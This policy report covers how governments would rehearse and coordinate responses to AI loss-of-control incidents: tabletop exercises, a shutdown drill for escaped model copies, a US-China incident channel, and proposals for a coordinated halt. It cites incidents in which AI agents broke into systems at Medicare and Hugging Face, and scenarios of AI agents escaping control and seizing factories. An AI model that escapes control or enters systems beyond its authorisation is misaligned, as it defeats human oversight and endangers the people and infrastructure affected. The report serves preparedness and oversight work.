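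Secrecy has made it harder to set priorities. Publishing the discoveries could help attackers, but without them security staff have had to rely on rumours about which algorithms are broken. NIST's statement of 3 December named none, according to Soghoian. The agencies could publish a ranked list of systems to fix first, without explaining the attacks. This would show a small water company where to begin, though careful readers would still draw conclusions from the list, as they already have from NSA's guidance.

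The warning also applies to Gruetzemacher's proposal for robots that need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. He assumes that systems that are secure now would also resist a superintelligence, and the December disclosures weaken that assumption. A government that adopted his idea would need a way to replace the algorithm in every robot, and a physical off switch in case the replacement came too late.

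## Testing the plan with exercises

Officials can rehearse an emergency plan in two main ways. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through what they would do as a facilitator reveals an invented crisis. In a live drill, they carry out some of the steps, such as phoning the night-time number, signing a mock order or switching off a machine.

A tabletop exercise is good for finding disagreements and gaps in authority. If two ministers each believe they would be in charge, an hour of discussion will probably reveal this. A tabletop is also cheap and can cover events too dangerous to stage, such as an attack on the power grid. But when a participant says "we suspend the account", the exercise doesn't test whether the cloud firm could do so at three in the morning.

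A drill can answer that question, at least for the staff and machines involved, but it can't show whether suspending the account was the right choice. Drills can also do damage, for example if someone cuts a data centre's power for practice and the backup generators don't start.

Small drills are easy to repeat, and repeating them can reveal failures that a single test would miss. Suppose nobody answers the government's emergency number one night in five. A single test call would still have an 80% chance of being answered, so officials could easily conclude that the line works. Fourteen answered calls in a row would be much better evidence, because a line this unreliable would produce that result only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04).

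### CISA's exercises in 2024

CISA held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024, according to MeriTalk. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, responding to a simulated cyberattack that involved an AI-enabled system. They looked for weaknesses in their response plans and for better ways to share information. A CISA official told CyberScoop that the exercise was partly meant to establish a common vocabulary with companies new to this work.

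According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise followed, and CISA planned to put the lessons from both into a playbook. The playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents and what CISA does with that information.

The first exercise, held in 2024, covered incidents that threaten an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information stored on any of them. That scope suits an attack on a bank's AI but is a poor fit for the Medicare breach, in which an AI agent entered an ordinary government website. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that the United States has rehearsed a loss of control over AI.

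### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND has come closer with a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which it ran four times over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were now taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

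The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted an assertive response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They did not think the country could do both. They found some steps worth taking in either case, including hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A government could authorise its duty officer to begin those steps before anyone has identified the attacker.

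All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to take it offline. They also wanted to attack the AI, and their suggestions went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, doubts that option in his own study. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need.

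The two groups that discussed the public could not agree on its role. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the response depended on.

These findings are more useful as a list of missing capabilities than as a forecast of what a cabinet would do. Only 7 of the 50 participants were current or former principals, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and one group had no principal. The week of uncertainty seems realistic, since OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to link it to OpenAI agents.

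Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied, such as a fast way to identify the attacker. This would better test which capabilities are worth buying. They would need many runs, though, because groups of a dozen people differ for all sorts of reasons.

### Exercises on related crises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 serving senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. In the scenario, their government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could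 download, so pressure on the first developer no longer helped.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. The scenario involved misuse, but both problems would be at least as serious if an AI had escaped.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Participants in Washington played American agencies and foreign governments as signs of foreign interference appeared. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded in April 2025 that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. Companies have since received the federal practices of October 2026.

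A later report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, on "societal warfare", covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploited Americans' anger about AI in a campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to identify the attacker in time. They also found that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. An exercise with only national officials would not reveal this problem.

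### What the AI companies rehearse

On 9 October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. The only on-the-record confirmation came from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which the company does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

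The rest comes from people Curi does not name. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders think it will happen within six to twelve months. The planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* repeats Curi's account, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither article describes a company practising the shutdown of an escaped model. OpenAI and Anthropic have replayed past incidents to test their monitors, which is closer to a drill, but a working monitor does not ensure that the person it alerts knows whom to call.

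### A model exercise

The exercise below is an example with an invented company and times. It combines a tabletop for officials with a small live drill for engineers.

Before the exercise, the organisers place three harmless dummy programs on real machines, two at a cloud firm and one at a university. Each comes with files as large as a real model's weights. The managers of those machines agree to the test, but the searchers don't know where the programs are. The lead official knows the month of the exercise but not the date. Every message includes the word "exercise", and nobody touches a real hospital system.

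| Time on Saturday | Message | Recipient | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 02:00 | An agent in an internal test has sent a very large file to an outside address | Developer's duty engineer | Pause the test, or establish that the alarm is false |
| 02:45 | A cloud firm reports a "security vulnerability" and an unusual account that someone opened with a stolen card | Government duty officer | Treat it as ordinary hacking, or wake the lead official |
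| 04:30 | The firm has found large files on machines that also hold hospital records; the developer says they are probably test data | Lead official | Suspend the account, isolate the building, or wait until a set time |
| 09:00 | The developer says it has stopped every copy | Lead official | Announce that the emergency is over, or ask for proof |

The second message copies the vague wording of OpenAI's email to Australia. The developer's reassurance in the third is wrong. A good response would be to suspend the account, save its records and warn the hospitals to get their paper forms ready. The official could then set a time, such as 05:15, to reconsider isolating the building.

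The fourth message is also wrong, because the university's copy is still running. The official should ask someone outside the developer to check before making an announcement.

| Measure | From | Until | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes to pause | First message | The test stops | 30 |
| Minutes to reach the decision-maker | Second message | Someone with authority to act answers | 30 |
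| Hours to first decision | Second message | That person chooses a course of action | 2 |
| Hours to verified shutdown | First message | An outside checker confirms that all three dummies have stopped | 8 |
| Customers cut off by mistake | First message | End of exercise | 0 |

The first target comes from OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responders, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) also describes. The other targets are guesses, and a government should replace them with figures based on how quickly it thinks an agent could spread.

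Suppose the engineer pauses the test at 02:20, but the duty officer reaches only voicemail until a deputy answers at 04:05. This step takes 80 minutes, so it fails. The developer reports a complete stop at 09:00, but searchers find the last dummy at the university at 15:30. The verified shutdown took 13.5 hours, although an observer who believed the developer would have recorded 7. If copies of an escaped AI doubled every three hours, one copy would become four during the 6.5 hours between the report and the real shutdown.

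The organisers should sometimes run an exercise in which the alarm is false, because participants who have practised only with real alarms may learn to shut down everything they can reach.

A company with less time could start with a shorter format. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes 60-minute role-plays from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that officials are using to judge whether an important video is fake.

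### How exercises mislead, and what an observer should check

In 2002 a retired Marine general played the enemy in Millennium Challenge, a large American war game, and sank much of the US fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. An AI exercise can also be scripted to succeed, for example if it includes no message telling players that a shutdown has failed. An independent observer should read the script beforehand and have the right to add a failure, such as a disconnected phone.

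In an exercise, a deputy playing a minister may order a shutdown that the real minister would put off for fear of voters. The observer should record who attended and whether the person with the legal power made the decision. In a tabletop exercise everyone is already in the room, so the organisers don't learn how long it takes to reach that person. Sending the leader away once, without warning, would also show whether the deputy can act.

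Exercises can give players unrealistically good information. In RAND's exercises, an expert briefs the players and answers their questions, and in the second turn of "Robot Insurgency" the players learn what caused the attack. This leaves more time to discuss policy, but the players miss much of the confusion they would face in a real attack. The observer should compare the exercise messages with the records of a real incident, and be suspicious if every message is prompt and true.

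**Lessons not acted on.** In 2016 British health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. The lessons included the need to plan for quarantine and to collect data on patients' contacts. When COVID-19 arrived four years later, Britain still could not trace contacts on a large scale.

Brennen's checklist for an incident policy has separate items for who makes decisions, who is accountable for the response and who revises the procedures. An observer can ask for those three names before the exercise begins. Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it is deployed, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The observer should ask to see that plan too.

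After the exercise, each lesson needs a person responsible for acting on it, a deadline and a test. The observer should not work for the agency or company being tested, and should be free to publish the results once the organisers have removed details that would help an attacker. Six months later, the observer should repeat the failed steps without warning. In the example above, that would mean phoning the lead official in the middle of the night again and hiding a new dummy at a different university.

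## Warning and consulting other governments

AI incidents cross borders easily, and a government that has rehearsed its own response many times can still misjudge how another country will react. When an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, the breach caused embarrassment rather than a military alert, because Australia is an American ally.

Suppose instead that an agent from a Chinese company broke into an American power company's control network. Investigators would first see stolen passwords and traffic from Chinese machines, as they would in an attack by the Chinese state. The company might not yet have realised that the agent was its own, as happened to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, so China's leaders might know no more than the Americans. The Americans would still have to choose between confronting China and asking for its help, the dilemma in RAND's "Robot Insurgency"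 exercise.

A country's emergency measures can also alarm its rivals. If a government cut its international network links to contain an AI, a rival might think it was preparing for war. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

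### How much a warning is worth

Suppose American officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect China to send a warning after 80% of accidents and a false warning, claiming an accident, in 20% of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to 80% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2)), and if none arrives, it falls to 20%.

Officials would learn nothing from a warning if an attacker were just as likely to send a false one. So a warning should include something an attacker would be reluctant to give away, such as a way to find and stop the AI agent. Governments also have a reason to report, because the other side will be suspicious of silence once it expects a warning.

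### The channel between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in May 2026. By July, officials were planning talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks took place during trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

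After the summit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
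| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Only the American deadline would allow a meeting in October. The two governments also disagree about what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

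The difference in names could cause confusion in an emergency, and neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States. On 10 November he said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would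 follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What happened in November

As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the promised dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Press accounts of the meeting mention neither a separate dialogue session nor a joint text. The governments could count the presidents' conversation as the promised dialogue, but the presidents also discussed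 trade, Iran and Taiwan in that hour, so they can hardly have compared methods for testing models.

The main addition was Bessent's statement on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, if China confirms it. But the Global Times account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, and Bessent did not define "major".

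There is no public evidence that the incident channel operates. Neither government appears to have announced a test message or an office to run the channel. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be an obvious occasion to announce both.

The channel also depends on trade relations. Bessent's counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and the two also negotiate tariffs. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The channel needs to keep working during such disputes, so the governments should give it its own staff and a separate agreement. The two militaries plan their own memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach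 consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Unless someone connects the two systems, an AI warning could reach the Treasury without reaching military commanders.

### What made earlier warning systems work or fail

Governments built each of the systems below after an emergency in which information had travelled too slowly.

| | Moscow–Washington hotline | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | International Health Regulations |
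| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency behind it | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Chernobyl, 1986 | SARS, 2002–2003 |
| What to report | Whatever a leader chooses | Radioactive releases that could affect safety in another country | Events that meet two of four criteria |
| Deadline | None | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after an assessment, which may take 48 |
| Recipient | The other leader | Affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | World Health Organization (WHO) |

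During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. It used teletype because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced translation errors. Operators tested it every hour. During the 1967 Middle East war, American officials used it to explain that American aircraft near the fighting were going to help the USS Liberty, which Israel had attacked. The Soviet Union might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

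Governments can lie over a hotline or refuse to answer it. In 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used one to claim that Afghanistan's government had invited the Soviet invasion. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It lists what a notice should contain, including the time, place, likely cause and expected spread of the release, and it requires contact points available at all hours. The IAEA tests these contact points in regular exercises.

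The convention relies on a country admitting that it had an accident. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. Foreign governments can at least detect radiation, but they might see no sign of an escaped AI running quietly on rented computers, so honest notification matters more for AI.

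Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report an outbreak to WHO if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. WHO can also follow up unofficial reports. On 1 January 2020 it asked China about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China replied on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours.

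The regulations have done less to protect countries that report honestly. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. A government that reported an escaped AI could expect similar treatment, such as foreign bans on its companies' models.

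### What a working channel needs

The standards below are proposals based on these precedents. Governments should adjust the times after testing them.

- *Notifiable events.* A short list avoids arguments over what counts as "serious". It could include an agent entering a system in the other country without permission, a model running outside its developer's control, an AI interfering with military or nuclear systems, and any emergency measure that the other side could mistake for preparation for war.
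- *Named officials.* Each country needs a duty officer and a deputy who can reach the head of government and the military command at any hour. The Norwegian rocket is a reminder to check that a notice travels beyond the office that receives it.
- *A deadline.* The health regulations can allow 72 hours in total, which is too long for an agent that can do damage overnight. A first notice might be due one hour after the national coordinator learns of the event, even if the cause is unknown, with technical details within 24 hours.
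- *Technical content.* The first notice should describe what the AI is doing, which systems it has reached and whether it is still running. It should also give the addresses or file sizes that defenders can search for, and explain what the sender is doing to stop it.
- *Authentication.* An AI that could imitate an official's voice could send a false warning. For the original hotline, each country delivered encryption tapes to the other through its embassy. Governments could do the same with single-use keys, which would also protect the channel if AI weakened ordinary cryptography.
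- *Regular tests.* Each side should send test messages at random hours and record how long the other takes to reply. Twice a year, they should practise with an invented incident in which the first notice is partly wrong.

The American and Chinese governments have named the leaders of their dialogue and spoken of prompt warnings, but they have published nothing on the other items. Keeping the contact details secret is reasonable, since an attacker could use them. But the governments could publish the list of notifiable events without helping anyone attack the channel, and AI companies need that list to know what to report to their own governments.

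### Agreements drafted before a crisis

The British foreign-policy institute Chatham House has made four recommendations for governing AI after a crisis, all of which require work before the crisis. The last column of the table below is an assessment based on the precedents and incidents described above.

| Recommendation | What it includes | Likely difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activate existing governance pathways | Agreements drafted in advance, links between technical experts, diplomatic back-channels, better information-sharing | Governments may leave the drafts unused |
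| Concentrate legitimate authority | AI safety institutes as trusted technical authorities, national crisis units, emergency powers with clear triggers and judicial limits | Ministries may compete for control |
| Enable technical intervention | Off switches, monitoring, and teams of experts from allied countries | Allied teams may have no access to a rival's data centres |
| Prepare effective framing | Joint investigations that establish the cause, and exercises in explaining it | Rivals may reject the findings |

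The first recommendation is the most useful for an emergency, because leaders would otherwise have to negotiate from scratch. Chatham House says governments must settle the draft agreement's scope and main obligations, make its parts adaptable to different crises, and be ready to enforce it through existing bodies as well as any new ones. They can postpone the hardest arguments, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each country gives up, until they decide whether to bring the agreement into force.

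Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of HFCs, gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a full draft years before other governments were ready to agree. That supports drafting early, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies, since no sudden disaster prompted the amendment. The nuclear convention is a closer match because it followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and its negotiators could start from guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published the year before.

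An AI version could begin with a notification agreement of a few pages, using the six standards above. Separate parts could cover preserving evidence, lending experts and suspending an account in another country's data centre. Officials could then sign only the parts that the emergency required. They should review the draft every year, because one written for chatbots would be of little use against agents. Limits on developing more capable AI would need a separate agreement that would be much harder to reach.

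### Who could declare an international AI emergency

No international body has a clear mandate to declare an AI emergency. WHO's director-general can declare a health emergency on the advice of an expert committee, but can then issue only non-binding recommendations. The UN secretary-general can bring an AI incident to the Security Council, which can make binding decisions, but either the United States or China, where most leading developers are based, can veto them.

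National AI safety institutes could publish a joint technical finding, and each government could then decide what action the finding required. Chatham House favours expanding the institutes' international network to host rapid-response teams, because the network's members already test models together. China would need a way to take part, or its government might dismiss the finding as a Western accusation.

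The finding should have several levels. When WHO's committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members could not agree whether COVID-19 was an international emergency, and the director-general declared one only on 30 January. An intermediate level would let experts warn governments while the experts were still unsure.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts and publishes an annual assessment that does not prescribe policy. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither deals with military AI or can issue orders.

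The panel could still define severity levels that the United States and China might both accept. After an incident, it could review which prevention measures had worked, as Chatham House suggests. Officials could use the dialogue to discuss a draft agreement informally. Chatham House expects such meetings to be too slow for the emergency itself and wants back-channels for that.

The United States and China disagree about the UN's role in AI governance. China's foreign ministry wants it to be central, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Smaller countries have the most to gain from UN involvement, because the channel between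 Washington and Beijing gives them no right to a warning.

### Why a government may stay silent

A government can't share information with other governments if its companies haven't reported it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that American and Chinese developers do not currently supply the information an AI safety channel would need. American developers still have no federal reporting duty. China's government has broad authority over technology companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's internal records.

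This gap could make the channel dangerous. In the earlier example, silence lowered the estimated chance of an accident from 50% to 20%. If China's government was silent only because a company had not told it about the incident, American officials would draw the wrong conclusion. Each side should be able to ask questions through the channel, and "we don't know yet" should count as an acceptable answer. Until companies have to report incidents quickly, neither government should treat silence as evidence of an attack.

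Lee and Hedlin want the United States to require testing of frontier models and to have an industry body or government agency choose and pay outside auditors. They want China's internet regulator to set the reporting rules and technical bodies to develop the tests. Both governments could make these changes without waiting for a treaty.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. A rival that received a report of an unreleased model's escape would learn that the model existed, what it could do and how its developer had failed to contain it. The rival might then search for a copy to steal. The first warning can leave out how the model was built and still help defenders find the model, but some risk remains. A government might reasonably delay the details for a few hours while it secured the weights, provided it had already sent the warning.

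Governments also fear sanctions, lawsuits and humiliation. They could agree not to use a prompt notice as the sole ground for punishing the country that sent it. This promise would be hard to enforce, and it should not protect a country that lied. The channel's staff should keep a list of incidents that they first learned about from victims or journalists, and ask the other government each time why it sent no notice.

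## Agreeing to slow or halt development

A warning helps another government defend itself against a dangerous AI, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. To prevent that, the companies or governments able to build it would have to agree to slow or halt development. Their options range from a pledge a company can withdraw at any time to a treaty that puts foreign inspectors inside data centres.

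Competition makes every option difficult. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain a couple of years.

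What an agreement must include depends on what each side wants. If both would rather slow down together than race, each needs only evidence that the other has slowed. If one would prefer to race ahead while the other waits, the agreement also needs penalties.

### Promises by companies

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. In 2026 another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for a slowdown, but signing a letter creates no enforceable duty.

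A company can rewrite its own safety policy. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is good evidence of competitive pressure, because the exception depends on how close the competitor is rather than on how dangerous the model is. A pause would also be most useful when the race is close. Anthropic still suspended some testing and training that summer, so a company may stop particular work after an incident even if it won't stop competing.

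In an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's report on the endorsements (2026). Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving but can't slow it down, whereas coordination could if enough companies joined. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may also break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

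Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Its reported terms don't limit how large a model a company may train or how soon it may release one. The accord could still help with a later slowdown, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check compliance with a limit sooner than new auditors could.

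### A coordinated slowdown: "AI 2040: Plan A"

If governments enforced a slowdown, companies would have much less reason to defect. *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes such a slowdown year by year. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a recommendation in the form of a scenario, not as a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

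| Period in the scenario | What the governments do |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2020s | The United States proposes joint regulation and China accepts |
| About 2030 | Both declare their compute and pause new training while they negotiate the permanent rules; existing models keep running |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
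| Mid-2030s | Both stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant humans, and use it for research on making stronger AI safe |
| About 2040 | Once certain that the AIs share human aims, they give them control over a few powers, such as nuclear weapons; superintelligence follows |

The agreement is meant to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reports the scenario's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. Alexander wrote parts of the scenario, but the post gives only his own opinion of it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan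 to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the estimated cost of the first monitoring hardware at under $10 billion. Later hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Under a proposal called "Total Research Transparency", companies would still compete, but they would have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models. The weights would stay secret, because a hidden project could use stolen or published weights to speed up its own research, and terrorists could remove a model's safeguards.

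To discourage either country from leaving the deal, the scenario places new data centres where the rival could seize them. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own chips rather than lose them, which the scenario calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The threat could fail if a government disabled the destruction mechanism or had already moved the chips. The race would then restart with far more compute than before. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes Larsen's own conditions for building so many data centres: rapid scaling must bring large benefits, and both the checks and the destruction of the chips must be reliable.

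During the long halt in the mid-2030s, safety depends mainly on preventing the AIs from escaping. Their data centres have network links so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies watch for suspicious behaviour. In the scenario, governments wait because these measures probably would not contain a superintelligence. Alexander thinks the wait could last much longer than the scenario suggests. He sees much less reason to hurry once trustworthy AIs control the most dangerous weapons, and would accept superintelligence in 2100 if the AIs needed that long to be sure it was safe.

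The authors considered a complete stop, which they call "Plan S", and think it would plausibly collapse within about a decade. The nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement with Iran lasted only a few years. If collapse is likely, it makes sense to use the time for research with more capable AI. If governments can keep an agreement going, or if that AI is dangerous, a complete stop is better. The authors accept this reasoning and say they are uncertain.

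### A halt that governments prepare now and use later

Governments could also build the means to halt AI development before deciding whether to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this an "Off Switch", meaning the technical equipment, laws and institutions needed to monitor AI development and restrict it on demand. The paper compares it with three other strategies: a US National Project, in which the government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide; Light-Touch, which roughly continues the present approach; and Threat of Sabotage, in which countries deter one another from taking AI development too far.

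| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with a harmful order, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the first strategy, and they describe the risk if governments manage to carry it out. The two researchers acknowledge that an Off Switch would be hard to build and is not a complete strategy.

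Planners should allow for the possibility that governments may fail to secure a halt. Suppose a successful halt would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, but governments have only a one-in-four chance of achieving it. Trying would reduce the overall risk to 8% (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10%), provided that a failed attempt doesn't add to the risk, for example by prompting companies to rush ahead before the rules take effect.

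People who disagree about superintelligence can all support a standby halt, but its weakness is the difficulty of deciding when to trigger it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments that wait for proof may act too late. If developers had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control every machine able to run it, which is far harder than preventing a large training run. Both points are reasons to set the trigger well below the level of capability that people fear.

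### A treaty ban

The most binding proposals would outlaw superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement is a few lines long and does not explain how to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues published a full draft agreement the following month.

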